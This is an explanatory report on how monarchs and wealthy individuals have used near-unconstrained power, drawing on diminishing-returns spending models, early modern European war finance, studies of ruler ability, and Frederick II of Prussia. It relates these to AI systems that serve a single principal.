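# How people have used near-unconstrained wealth and power, and what this suggests for AI that serves one person

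## The question and the economic argument behind it

Some monarchs, dictators, billionaires and lottery winners have held near-unconstrained wealth or power, meaning that few laws, rivals or shortages limited it in practice. How they used it is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers may build AI systems that do what one person wants. If such a system becomes capable enough, everyone else's future will depend a good deal on what that person will want.

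An AI system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it serves. A principal could be a user, a company or a government, but this report considers the case of a single individual. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) thinks it fairly likely that one person or a small group will gain control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

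### Two meanings of "aligned"

People who work on AI safety use the word "aligned" in at least two ways, and the question about the principal arises in only one of them. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the narrower meaning, in which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer likes them, the assistant is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges, because they were trying to do what the employer wanted and were only mistaken about what that was. An aligned assistant would also ask which fruit to buy if the choice mattered enough to justify the interruption. Christiano called this narrower meaning "intent alignment" in an interview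 on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Value alignment means building an AI to act on good values of its own, whoever gives the instructions. Suppose a landowner tells an AI to buy a spring and divert it into a private lake. The purchase is legal, but a village downstream has no other water. An intent-aligned AI might check that the landowner knows about the village, since he may well care, but it would go ahead if he still told it to. A value-aligned AI would refuse no matter who asked.

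Christiano's definition of intent alignment covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing and explicitly leaves open which thing is right. That is a sensible way to divide up a research problem, but it means that complete success at intent alignment does not determine what the AI ends up doing. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* argues that a fully aligned system pursues human goals, so if it is powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever controls it holds more concentrated power than anyone has ever had. The paper adds that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

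*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem (2026)* explains why it is hard to avoid the problem by making all of humanity the principal. People value conflicting things, so there are effectively no preferences that everyone shares. Values abstract enough for nearly everyone to accept, such as justice or welfare, are too general to determine what a machine should do. Researchers are working on methods that represent conflicting views without merging them, but a developer in a hurry may find it simpler to let the system obey one person.

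### Why a rich enough person might spend almost everything on others

Some people argue that it matters much less than one would think which person the AI serves, because anyone who is rich enough and not wholly selfish will soon run out of things they want for themselves, and the rest of their wealth will go to other people.

Christiano gave part of this argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He wrote that people rarely want to spend a significant fraction of civilization's resources on themselves, and that their concern for others tends to widen once their basic needs are met. He offered these as impressions, and warned that he had formed them mostly among academics and intellectuals. His main argument was about patience. People who care about the distant future save more and put more effort into shaping it, so over a long enough period they end up with most of the influence.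 Even if this holds for a whole society, it takes a great deal of time and many people competing, and a person who takes command of an obedient AI next year has not been through that selection. Only his observations about what people want once they have enough apply to a single principal.

The full version comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in a very wealthy future would aim at what is good. They state the argument in order to say how far they accept it. Its steps are roughly these:

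1. Most people want things for themselves and also care, at least slightly, about others.
2. Wants for oneself level off quickly. A second house adds less to a life than the first did, and a tenth adds less again.
3. Concern for others levels off more slowly, and perhaps not at all. To someone who wants to cure children of a disease, the thousandth child matters about as much as the first.
4. People who decide deliberately will put each dollar where it does most for the things they care about.

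It follows that a poor person spends nearly everything on their own needs, and that past some level of wealth nearly every further dollar goes to others.

A small formula makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let W be a person's total wealth, c what they spend on themselves, and g what they spend on others. The person chooses c and g to make

ln(c) + a·g

as large as possible, subject to c + g = W. The natural logarithm, ln, is a standard way of describing a want that levels off: each doubling of c adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 1 million dollars to 2 million counts for as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. The number a is the satisfaction the person gets from each dollar that goes to others. It stays the same however many dollars have gone before.

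One more dollar spent on oneself adds 1/c, and one more dollar spent on others adds a. The person keeps spending on themselves as long as 1/c is larger than a. Once c reaches 1/a, every further dollar goes to others, so own spending stays at 1/a however large W becomes.

If a = 1/(10 million dollars), a person with only 100,000 dollars to spend values another dollar for themselves 100 times as highly as a dollar for others, and gives nothing. With 1 billion dollars and the same values, that person spends 10 million, or 1 percent, on themselves and 990 million on others. With 100 billion, they keep 0.01 percent for themselves.

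People who care less about others still give, but only once they are richer. Someone who cares a hundredth as much about others stops spending on themselves at 1 billion dollars, so as a billionaire they give away nothing, but with a trillion they would give away 99.9 percent. The argument therefore looks strongest for advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, and at that scale almost any concern for others, however weak, would seem to be enough to make them give.

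The argument doesn't require a logarithm. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* states the same idea more generally as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x stands for goods for oneself, y for altruistic goods, and f is strictly concave, which means that each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. That condition is slightly too weak to give the result. If f(x) were x + ln(x), each extra unit for oneself would add less than the last but always more than the 1 that a unit for others adds, so that person would never give anything, however wealthy. For the result to hold, the returns to selfish spending have to fall below the value the person places on giving, and whether they do is an empirical question about particular people.

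Step 3 can fail as well. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention someone for whom things are about as good as they can get once friends and family live good lives and the future is not abjectly bad. That person cares about others, but this concern is satisfied almost as quickly as the wish for a second house, so the argument doesn't show where the remaining billions would go.

### Goals that do not level off

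MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious objection in the same essay. Some wants for oneself may never level off, and they see nothing incoherent in having such wants. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. They might want to own galaxies the way other people collect stamps, or want more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines do nobody any good.

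Adding one such want to the formula is enough to reverse the result. Let m be spending on monuments to oneself, and let the person now maximise

ln(c) + b·m + a·g

subject to c + m + g = W. If b is larger than a, a dollar of monuments always beats a dollar for others. Own consumption stops at 1/b, monuments take everything else, and g is zero. The difference between b and a can be small. With a = 1/(10 million dollars) as before and b = 1/(9 million dollars), monuments matter to this person only about 11 percent more than other people do. The table compares the two people.

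| Total wealth (dollars) | Without the monument goal | With the monument goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 million on self | 5 million on self |
| 20 million | 10 million on self, 10 million on others | 9 million on self, 11 million on monuments |
| 1 billion | 10 million on self, 990 million on others | 9 million on self, 991 million on monuments |
| 100 billion | 10 million on self, the rest on others | 9 million on self, the rest on monuments |

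The person with the monument goal cares about others exactly as much as the person without it, and gives them nothing.

The switch is so abrupt because both satisfactions rise linearly with spending. If each grew with the square root of spending instead, and monuments weighed twice as heavily as other people, the two would share the surplus 80 to 20 at every level of wealth. Real people are probably closer to this than to the all-or-nothing case. But even when satisfaction isn't linear, the largest share tends to go to whichever goal levels off most slowly as wealth increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this part of the argument, but they doubt that the slowest goal to level off will be an altruistic one.

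How common are such goals among actual people? Nobody can yet buy a galaxy, but economists have studied two humbler candidates.

One is a longer life. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones try to explain why health care's share of American resources rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In their simplest model, a person's lifetime satisfaction is the number of years they can expect to live multiplied by the satisfaction of each year. A third car adds very little to a year that is already comfortable, whereas an extra year adds a whole comfortable year. As people get richer, the best use of their money therefore shifts from consumption towards survival, and their projections typically put the ideal health share above 30 percent by the middle of this century. The model describes a whole society rather than one very rich person. Hall and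 Jones also consider a rival explanation, the invention of expensive treatments, which they think is incomplete but don't dismiss. Their result depends on money being able to buy more years. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they paid, health spending would stop rising once people could expect to reach that age.

That proviso also matters for the optimistic argument. Rich people's wants may level off today partly because there is nothing more for them to buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more advanced technology to give people more ways to spend money on themselves, so those wants could start growing again.

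The other candidate is wealth itself. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared American survey data from 1983 to 1995 with the standard theory that people save to spend later. If that were the motive, rich people should run their fortunes down in old age or convert them into annuities, which pay an income for life. The average household over 65 held about 55 percent of its wealth in that form, counting the value of its home, but the richest 1 percent held only about 10 percent and did not noticeably run their wealth down. They did not seem to be saving for their children either. Only 2 percent of the richest households named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and essentially none of the wealthy elderly without children reported spending more than their income. Carroll acknowledged that the samples of very rich people were small. He concluded that the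 simplest model that fits the facts is one in which people want wealth as an end in itself, or for the power and status that come with holding it. In the formula, m can therefore be unspent money as well as something visible like a monument.

Status raises a further difficulty because it is a positional good, something a person values for having more of it than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a person who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. That person will stop building only if the rival does, and if each wants more than the other, neither has a stopping point. The ceiling on spending therefore depends on other people's resources as well as the person's own tastes. It could in principle be very low, since a person with no living rival might satisfy the wish for almost nothing, unless they compare themselves with people from the past.

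Ideological goals pose a different problem, because the person who holds them may not see them as selfish. In the formula, g is whatever the person counts as spending on others. Someone convinced that the good of mankind lies in one religion, or one way of organising farms, will see spending on that cause as generosity, include it in g, and may pursue it without limit. The diminishing-returns argument correctly predicts that their wants for themselves will level off and the rest of their resources will go to the cause, but it doesn't show that the cause does anyone any good.

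MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends in a much richer future, but that the argument is not strong evidence that most will. They estimate that present-day billionaires give away around 6 percent of their investment income, which does little to change their view. Their rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants rise in proportion to their resources as among people in general. If one person in 100 is altruistic in the relevant sense, then about one in ten of those with unlimited wants would be, and the other nine would want something else. That guess falls far short of supporting the claim that any sufficiently rich person can be relied on to be altruistic.

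### What to ask of each case

The formula can't settle which sort of person a principal is likely to be, because its result depends entirely on which goals one puts into it and how one weights them. The lives of people who had the means are better evidence. Three questions apply to each of them. Which of the person's goals kept absorbing resources as their resources grew? On which goals did their spending level off? What could anyone have foreseen, and who did foresee it?

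The last of these is the one that would matter to someone deciding whether to build an AI that obeys a particular person, and the top row of the table shows why it is hard to know in advance. With 5 million dollars, the two people spend their money identically. One of them already wants monuments as strongly as they ever will but has not yet spent a dollar on them, so an observer with perfect records of both people's spending could not tell which one it was. To find out, the observer would have to look at what the person had written or said, or at how they behaved on the few occasions when they already had full control of something.

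## European monarchs, 1000–1800: spending on war and the weight of the ruler's ability

Europe's hereditary monarchs are a good place to begin because there were hundreds of them and many of their governments kept accounts. Even an absolute king needed some support from powerful nobles to raise taxes or troops, and nobles and merchants often favoured war for their own reasons. But the king, or a minister acting for him, usually decided whether to fight, and war was a government's largest expense.

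### Palaces and armies

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) estimates that the major powers spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on the military between 1500 and 1800. In England, France and Prussia, the share could rise well above 90 percent when subsidies to allies and payments on past war debts were included. The rest went to justice, palaces, transport and famine relief.

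Versailles, the palace of Louis XIV of France, is probably the best-known case of royal extravagance. Hoffman finds that the palace and grounds cost less than 2 percent of French tax revenue over the 53 years of construction, even at the highest estimate of 100 million livres. Total revenue must therefore have exceeded 5 billion livres, so Versailles cost about as much as the crown collected in an average year. If the army and navy received 40 to 80 percent of 5 billion livres, that was 2 to 4 billion, or 20 to 40 times the cost of the palace.

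In diminishing-returns terms, Louis's spending on comfort levelled off very early, and he spent most of the rest on war. Even the 2 percent probably overstates what he spent on living well, since a palace on that scale was meant to impress people. But kings taxed and borrowed largely in order to fight, and subjects who would pay for a campaign might not have paid for a second Versailles. The budget shares therefore don't quite show what a king would have done with money he could spend freely.

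War became less frequent. Hoffman reports that the principal powers were at war, on average, for 71 percent of the years from 1550 to 1600. That figure fell in each following half-century, to 66, 54, 43 and finally 29 percent in 1750–1800. But the military's share of spending stayed high, so the years of peace freed little money for anything else.

### Why kings wanted wars

Kings learned early to want military success. At seven, the future Philip IV of Spain could besiege a toy fortress with a model of his father's army in the Netherlands. At eight, the future Louis XIII of France went from toy weapons to real muskets. Louis XIV told his son that war was a way for a king to distinguish himself and meet the public's expectations. Galileo called war a "royal sport". This education makes the wars they fought as kings less surprising, but nearly all princes received it, so it does little to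 predict which of them would fight most.

It is harder to explain why two kings who both wanted a province didn't strike a bargain. If both can see who would probably win, the likely loser can hand over what he would lose anyway, and both save their soldiers. Economists and political scientists have proposed explanations for why such bargains fail, and Hoffman thinks two of them fit early modern Europe especially well.

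Kings decided on war and enjoyed the glory of victory, while taxpayers and conscripts outside the elite, who had little political voice, bore most of the cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a war costs a kingdom 100 and brings benefits worth 30, a net loss of 70. If the king personally receives 20 of the benefits and bears 5 of the costs, he gains 15 and has reason to keep fighting. Hoffman concludes that rulers probably provided far more "defence" than their average subject would have wanted, and much of it consisted of attacking other people.

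Kings also fought over things they could not divide. Two rulers could split a province or a sum of money, but they could not split glory or a military reputation, because both had to be won in battle. Some territory was nearly as hard to trade, because nothing the other side could offer would make up for losing it. During negotiations with Sweden in 1715, Peter the Great of Russia told his envoy that he would not consider returning Riga and Swedish Livonia, since losing them would endanger Saint Petersburg and everything else he had conquered.

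Hoffman notes that glory is also a positional good, because one king's victory is another king's defeat. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an imaginary collector of galactic art to show how rivalry can keep a want from levelling off. Early modern Europe had a dozen or so real cases of such rivalry, though the rulers' motives were mixed and changed over time. Religion became less important as a reason for war in the seventeenth century, and glory counted for less in the eighteenth, when a major power might fight to protect its reputation, gain trade, or take land from a weaker neighbour.

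In a blog post that reviews Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* and shares its title, Peter Turchin objects that the pursuit of glory was not peculiar to Europe. He asks whether Alexander, Caesar, Genghis Khan, Timur and the Japanese warlord Hideyoshi glorified war any less than Louis XIV did. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Hoffman also writes that rulers elsewhere in Eurasia could be just as obsessed with glory. Turchin's list also can't show how common the motive was among rulers in general, because he chose these men for their conquests.

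His own explanation of the motive is that when war is intense enough to wipe out whole societies, the ones that glorify war survive. Between 1450 and 1914 the number of independent states in Europe fell from more than 500 to around 30. If he is right, centuries of selection did much to shape the royal desire for glory, and a person who came to power from a peaceful background might not share it. European kings would then be a rather poor guide to what people in general do with great power.

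### What two rivals spend

Hoffman built a small mathematical model of these wars, which he calls a tournament. He used it in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) and in the later book mainly to explain how constant fighting taught Europeans to make better use of gunpowder. We can also use it to see how much two people will spend on a prize that only one of them can have.

Two rulers, 1 and 2, each decide how many resources to commit to a war. The expected payoff to ruler i is

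P·z_i/(z1 + z2) − c_i·z_i − b

P is the value of the prize to whoever wins it, whether that is glory, territory, trade or a disputed crown. The resources that ruler i commits are z_i, which covers soldiers, ships, weapons, fortifications and supplies. His chance of winning is his share of everything the two of them commit, z_i/(z1 + z2). The cost to him of each unit is c_i, and this is a political cost, such as the resistance he meets when he raises a tax. Finally, b is the fixed cost of having an army and a tax system at all, which Hoffman assumes is the same for both. (These letters have nothing to do with the b and c in the formula for personal spending.)

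Each ruler adds resources until one more unit raises his expected winnings by exactly what it costs him. For ruler 1, an extra unit adds P·z2/(z1 + z2)², so he stops when that equals c1. Ruler 2 stops when P·z1/(z1 + z2)² equals c2. Adding the two conditions together gives P/(z1 + z2) = c1 + c2, so total spending is

z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and both costs are 1. Total spending is then 50, or 25 from each ruler. Each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50 on average, and bears a cost of 25, so each ends up with 25 before subtracting b. If both find a way to raise troops at half the political cost, total spending doubles to 100. Each ruler now commits 50 units at 0.5 apiece, so the cost to each is still 25. Their chances are still even and each still ends up with 25, but their subjects now supply twice as many soldiers and twice as much money.

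| Cost per unit to ruler 1 and ruler 2 | Total spending | Ruler 1's payoff before b | Ruler 2's payoff before b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 67 | 44 | 11 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Rulers do it anyway because, as the middle row shows, one who halves his costs before his rival does goes from 25 to 44, while the rival drops to 11 and has to catch up. In an admiring review of the book, the historian Jari Eloranta (2016) complains that Hoffman plays down how states financed their wars. Eloranta notes that first the Dutch and then the British had a great advantage because they could borrow from their own merchants at low interest. In the model, this would lower c for those states only. An AI that carried out its owner's orders without having to be persuaded or paid would presumably lower c too, and if a rival also had one, the bottom row would apply.

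The figures also depend on the rivals being fairly evenly matched. If b were more than 11, ruler 2 in the middle row would do better not to fight, and ruler 1 could take the prize for little more than the fixed cost. An overwhelmingly strong ruler might therefore spend less on war than one of two equals. This applies better to a province or a trade monopoly than to glory, because a king who wins unopposed gains little glory and may look for another opponent.

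Hoffman admits that more complicated models better explain when states fight and when they stay at peace. He chose his simpler model partly because war in early modern Europe was nearly constant.

### How safe the thrones were

From 1500 to 1790, no major monarch in western Europe lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war, which weakens the defence that kings had to fight because a ruler who lost would lose everything. Hoffman's count covers seven major powers and treats a sovereign as deposed if the victors or anyone else exiled, imprisoned, maimed or executed him, or forced him to kill himself. Including civil wars changes the result only for Britain, where 29 percent of losing sovereigns were deposed. Defeat became much more dangerous for rulers after 1790. Excluding civil wars, 25 percent of losing sovereigns were then deposed in France, 20 percent in Spain and 50 percent in Sweden.

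Fear of removal therefore doesn't explain these wars. A king who attacked a neighbour and failed might give up a little territory, but he kept his crown. Some kings also attacked without being threatened, as Charles VIII of France did when he invaded Italy in 1494. The risk of losing the throne after a lost foreign war was zero throughout, so it can't explain the long decline in fighting before 1790 either.

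Hoffman's count shows that a king could survive losing a war, but not that he could have survived without an army, and the hundreds of small states that vanished suggest that weakness was dangerous. So defence may well explain why kings kept armies, even if it doesn't explain how often they attacked. Kings also had enemies at home, and Hoffman mentions in a footnote that a ruler might start a war to show potential rivals that he was too fierce to oppose. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters* has information on how the previous ruler died for 203 European reigns, many of them medieval. In 11 percent of them, the cause was murder or execution.

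Many of these monarchs did not have secure power in the strict sense, because they had realistic reason to fear being removed or killed. They still pose a problem for the view that secure power improves people, because safety from foreign enemies did not make them peaceful.

### What an able ruler changed

Budgets show what kings paid for, but not whether it mattered who was king. Another monarch in Louis's position might have produced much the same France. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* (2025) is the main study of this question and the most careful. It compares 339 reigns, about a fifth of them regencies, in 13 states between roughly 1000 and 1800.

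The ability ratings come from Frederick Adams Woods, an American lecturer in biology who based them on historians' accounts of royal families and published them in 1913. He judged 123 of these rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how well each state did during the reign, in areas such as finance, trade, law and order, territory and prestige. The two sets of grades are closely correlated, but that could easily be because historians, and Woods after them, called rulers able when their countries had prospered.

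To get round this, Ottinger and Voigtländer needed a cause of differences in kings' ability that was unrelated to the state of the kingdom, and they used inbreeding. Succession rules generally put the next heir on the throne regardless of his ability, and the dynasties had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that inbreeding tends to harm children's mental ability. How inbred an heir was therefore had little to do with the state of the kingdom he would inherit.

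The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in percent, that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for the child of first cousins, 12.5 for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain's coefficient was 25.36. His parents were uncle and niece, but so many of their ancestors had also married relatives that he was slightly more inbred than the child of a brother and sister. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and as king he could not govern, choose ministers or keep them in power. Carlos III, who was from a different dynasty and took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Woods thought him efficient and well balanced, and Spain did well under him.

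Inbreeding and ability are both expressed in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely values are spread. On Woods's scale, a little over two standard deviations separate an incapable ruler from a capable one. A ruler who was one standard deviation more inbred than another was about 0.29 standard deviations less able, and his state's territory shrank by about 4.7 percent relative to the other's. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, one standard deviation more ability increased a state's territory by 4.7/0.29, or about 16 percent, over a reign. The same calculation gives a 14 percent increase in urban population.

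That condition matters because a king in trouble might have married a cousin for political reasons and left his heir both inbred and in trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, which nobody at the time could have calculated, and got similar results. They also found no sign that height, strength or length of life accounted for the effect. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties bred better rulers, so any bias in his grades should have hidden the result. A research assistant who rated 171 of the same rulers from encyclopedias gave 98 the same grade as Woods and only 20 the opposite grade. That is respectable agreement, but the grades of individual kings are still open to argument.

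To illustrate the size of the effect, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate how Spain's European territory would have changed from 1500 to 1790 if its rulers had been only as inbred as the average Prussian ruler. In their estimate, it grows by 58 percent instead of shrinking by 7 percent. It would be unwise to take this literally, since Spain's neighbours would have resisted, but it suggests that who ruled could matter a great deal.

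More capable rulers also fought fewer international wars. States were in some conflict for 56 percent of the average reign. A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability cut the share of years spent in conflicts with other states by about 11 percentage points, but had no clear effect on internal conflicts. When more capable rulers did fight, they lost a smaller share of their battles. Ottinger and Voigtländer infer that these rulers chose their wars well.

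The study measures ability, not goals, so it can't show that cleverer kings cared less about glory. Woods deliberately left moral traits out of his ratings as far as he could. A king might start fewer wars because he wanted glory less, or because he wanted it just as much but had the sense to avoid wars he would lose. The gains in territory fit the second explanation at least as well.

These gains also came at someone's expense. Woods rated Maria Theresa of Austria able, and although Frederick II of Prussia took Silesia from her, Austria ended her reign 7 percent larger because she had acquired land from Poland, which counts as success for Austria. Nearly all of the growth in urban population under able rulers also came from gaining cities or avoiding their loss. Cities that stayed within a state throughout a reign grew no faster under an able ruler than under a poor one. But law and order,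 public finances, trade and ordinary living conditions all tended to improve under abler monarchs, so their subjects seem to have benefited too.

A person's own ability would matter much less if a highly capable AI served them. Carlos II could not find or keep good ministers, and such an AI would do much of a good minister's work. Differences between people with such AIs would then come mostly from what each of them wanted, a factor Woods left out.

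### Kings under a parliament

The effect of ability nearly disappeared where a parliament could check the king. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each monarch year by year on a scale from 1 to 7. England, for example, dropped from 5 to 1 when Charles I began to rule without Parliament in 1629. They counted a ruler as constrained if the score averaged above 4 between ten and five years before the reign began, so that the ruler's own conduct could not affect it. Among unconstrained rulers, an extra standard deviation of ability led to about 14 percent more territory and 16 percent more urban population. Among constrained rulers, both estimates were slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

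This finding is the most relevant to anyone designing limits on a powerful person, but it rests on fewer than 20 constrained reigns, about 5 percent of the total. The result also holds with a cruder measure of constraint, the share of years in each century in which a parliament met. On that measure, the ruler's ability stops mattering once parliament meets in about half of all years.

A parliament can make the king's talents matter less without changing what the state does. England's strong Parliament gave the country some protection against a bad king and removed most of the benefit of a good one, but war still consumed most of the budget in Hoffman's figures for 1688 to 1790. Parliament could interfere in foreign affairs, but foreign policy remained the king's prerogative, and merchants had their own reasons to like a naval war.

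A war could also end such protection. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, study the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, the largest conflict in Europe before modern times. They use troop movements planned in secret military messages to estimate how exposure to the war affected towns and their rulers. During the war, rulers gained more power in order to prevent plunder and organise supplies. Afterwards, they used that power for propaganda and repression, and dismantled parliaments that had obstructed them.

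## Frederick II of Prussia: principles written before taking power

Unlike most European kings, Frederick II of Prussia explained in advance how he meant to rule. As crown prince he wrote the *Anti-Machiavel*, a book on the duties of rulers. The French writer Voltaire edited and published it in September 1740, a few months after Frederick came to the throne at the age of 28. That December, Frederick invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province. He reigned for 46 years, long enough to see what became of each of his principles.

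### The book and its exceptions

In *The Prince* (1532), Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers on how to win and keep power, by deceit and cruelty if necessary. Frederick wrote a book replying to him chapter by chapter. According to the University of Oxford's *Anti-Machiavel, 1740* (2012), Frederick's book grew out of a disagreement in 1738, when Voltaire sent him a draft history that presented Machiavelli as a great man of his time.

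The best-known idea is in the first chapter, where Frederick wrote that a sovereign is only the first servant of his people. According to the historian Avi Lifschitz, in *Philosophy and Political Agency in the Writings of Frederick II of Prussia*, Frederick reasoned that people gave up their natural liberty so that a ruler would protect their lives and property, and that the ruler's authority comes from that agreement, not from God. No reigning monarch had publicly endorsed such a theory before. But Frederick gave subjects no right to rebel and no assembly to supervise the king, so they could not remove a king who served them badly.

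Frederick's idea of the ruler as "first servant" also did not require selflessness. From 1736 on, Voltaire encouraged him to think that a good king pursues his own pleasure and glory together with his people's welfare. Lifschitz argues that Frederick held this view throughout his career, and played down only Voltaire's assumption that the king would pursue these aims almost entirely by peaceful means. In *L'antimachiavélisme, de la Renaissance aux Lumières*, a volume edited by Dierkens (1997), Yves Charles Zarka quotes a version of the "first servant" sentence that adds that the ruler should be the instrument of his people's happiness, as they are of his glory.

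Frederick condemned conquest. He wrote that new provinces do not make a ruler's old ones richer, and that a conqueror deceives himself if he expects conquest to make him happier. He was especially hard on people who exploit a lucky moment. Machiavelli had remarked that ability is wasted without opportunity. Frederick answered that, coming from "this scoundrel", the remark meant only that cheats and reckless men need favourable circumstances to use their talents.

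In the last chapter of the *Anti-Machiavel*, Frederick accepted several causes for war as just. A king could fight to repel an attack, to help an ally, or to enforce a disputed right, since no court could judge between kings. He could also attack first if a neighbour was becoming dangerously strong. The king himself would judge whether his claim was good or his neighbour dangerous.

### From accession to invasion

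Frederick at first ruled much as an admirer of the book would have hoped. Within days of becoming king he abolished torture, except in cases such as treason and mass murder, and in June he wrote that the state must tolerate all religions and let people seek salvation in their own way. He also restored the philosopher Christian Wolff to the university chair from which Frederick's father had removed him. Voltaire wrote to Frederick on 18 June 1740 that the king had already fulfilled almost all of Voltaire's predictions.

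Other signs that summer were less reassuring. Frederick disbanded his father's expensive regiment of giant grenadiers, but he used the savings to help raise new units that added about 10,000 men to the army. Law & Liberty's *Encountering a Philosopher-King* notes that he also tried, though not very hard, to stop publication of his book. His motive is unclear. He may simply have realised that remarks about current politics were awkward coming from a king, and Voltaire's authorised edition did alter some passages for that reason.

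In October the Austrian emperor Charles VI died unexpectedly, leaving his lands to his daughter, Maria Theresa. Frederick's father had ratified the Pragmatic Sanction, the agreement by which the main European powers accepted her succession. According to The Spectator (1915), Frederick himself also seems to have sent her strong assurances of friendship. In December his troops marched into Silesia.

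### The reasons he gave

Frederick's fullest account of his reasoning before the invasion is in his *Notes to Himself on the Invasion of Silesia* (1740). He began by claiming that Prussia had a better title to Silesia than to any of the emperor's other lands, and added in the same sentence that Silesia would suit his family best. His other reasons were practical. His troops were better than his neighbours' and could move sooner, and if he waited, Saxony might gain territory first. England and France were quarrelling, so one or the other would always offer him an alliance. Russia might object, but he could bribe its leading ministers. He decided to occupy Silesia before winter and negotiate afterwards, because he expected negotiation alone to win him only trifles. He considered the Amsterdam merchants who had invested in Silesia, but not the people who lived there.

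Fame does not appear in the notes. In March 1741, Frederick wrote from the campaign to his friend Charles-Étienne Jordan that he had gone to war because of his youth, his passions and his desire for glory. He admitted that the thought of seeing his name in the newspapers and later in history had seduced him. In 1746, he listed his reasons for war as the disputed inheritance, a strong army, sound finances and a full treasury, "and perhaps also the desire to make a name for myself" (reproduced in *The Habsburg heiress versus the European world of men*).

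We can't tell from this how much each motive mattered. Frederick was young and writing to a friend in the middle of a campaign, so he might have exaggerated his passion for glory, and when he was planning the war he had little reason to list vanity among its advantages. But he admitted wanting fame twice, five years apart, and the admission did him no credit, so it is probably true. He seems to have taken the legal claim less seriously. According to a review in the Free Beacon, he congratulated the diplomats who prepared the historical case for it as "good charlatans".

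### What became of each principle

Religious toleration lasted, and so did considerable freedom to publish, though people at the time disagreed about how much. The playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, who had left Prussia, wrote in 1769 that Berlin's famous freedom amounted to printing as much nonsense against religion as one liked, and that Prussia was the most slavish state in Europe. His friend Friedrich Nicolai, a publisher still working in Berlin, replied that authors there could write much more freely against despotism than in Austria, though they had no part in government. Lifschitz sides mainly with Nicolai, who was better placed to know. A British visitor in the 1770s found Berliners openly discussing even pamphlets that attacked the king's foreign policy. But Frederick restricted discussion of military affairs, and most Jews in Prussia still faced serious legal discrimination.

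Frederick's legal reforms also partly followed his principles. Jurists drafted a new code in the 1780s, and the government took the unusual step of consulting the public. The draft described the state as founded on the people, but it also preserved the nobility's traditional privileges. Frederick also left serfdom largely unchanged, and in 1777 he defended the agrarian system by citing agreements between landowners and peasants. The historian Friedrich Meinecke, in *Machiavellism* (1924), thinks his basic motive was to protect the army, which drew its officers from the landowners and its recruits from the peasants.

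Meinecke also helps to explain why Frederick kept so closely to his principle of toleration. In the sixteenth century, rulers enforced a single religion partly because they feared revolt. Frederick had a secure throne and a large army, so he could let his subjects believe what they liked at little risk to himself. He generally followed his humane principles when they did not reduce the state's power, but Meinecke finds that when they did, he always put state necessity, as he understood it, first.

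The army was the most expensive commitment. Frederick inherited about 80,000 soldiers and left nearly 200,000. The population also more than doubled, partly through conquest, so the army was no larger relative to the population. Meinecke calls its recruitment and training barbaric in many respects, but Frederick never seems to have asked whether his ideas about humanity applied to them.

Frederick kept to the idea of the ruler as a servant and applied it strictly to himself. He worked hard, delegated little and had little family life. In January 1757, during the Seven Years' War, he ordered that if the enemy captured him, his ministers must offer neither a province nor a ransom for him, and must carry on the war as if he had never existed. But he changed his description of whom he served, from the people in 1740 to the state in *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers* (1777), and the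 state's needs could include a province that its people had never asked for.

Frederick's rule about war was the first to weaken, and he had to keep reinterpreting it. His invasion of Silesia fell under the exception for disputed rights, if one accepts his claim. The exception for forestalling an enemy fits his attack on Saxony in August 1756 rather well. The National Interest's *On the Fritz*, a review of Tim Blanning's biography of Frederick, quotes the Austrian minister Kaunitz as saying in 1755 that Prussia would have to be destroyed for the Habsburg monarchy to survive. Austria, France and Russia, with help from Sweden and most of the German states, then fought for more than six years to break Prussia up, and nearly succeeded. But Austria was so hostile largely because Frederick had taken Silesia, which Blanning calls his "original sin". Nobody was threatening his throne in 1740, and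 much of the danger that later justified attacking Saxony came from his own first war.

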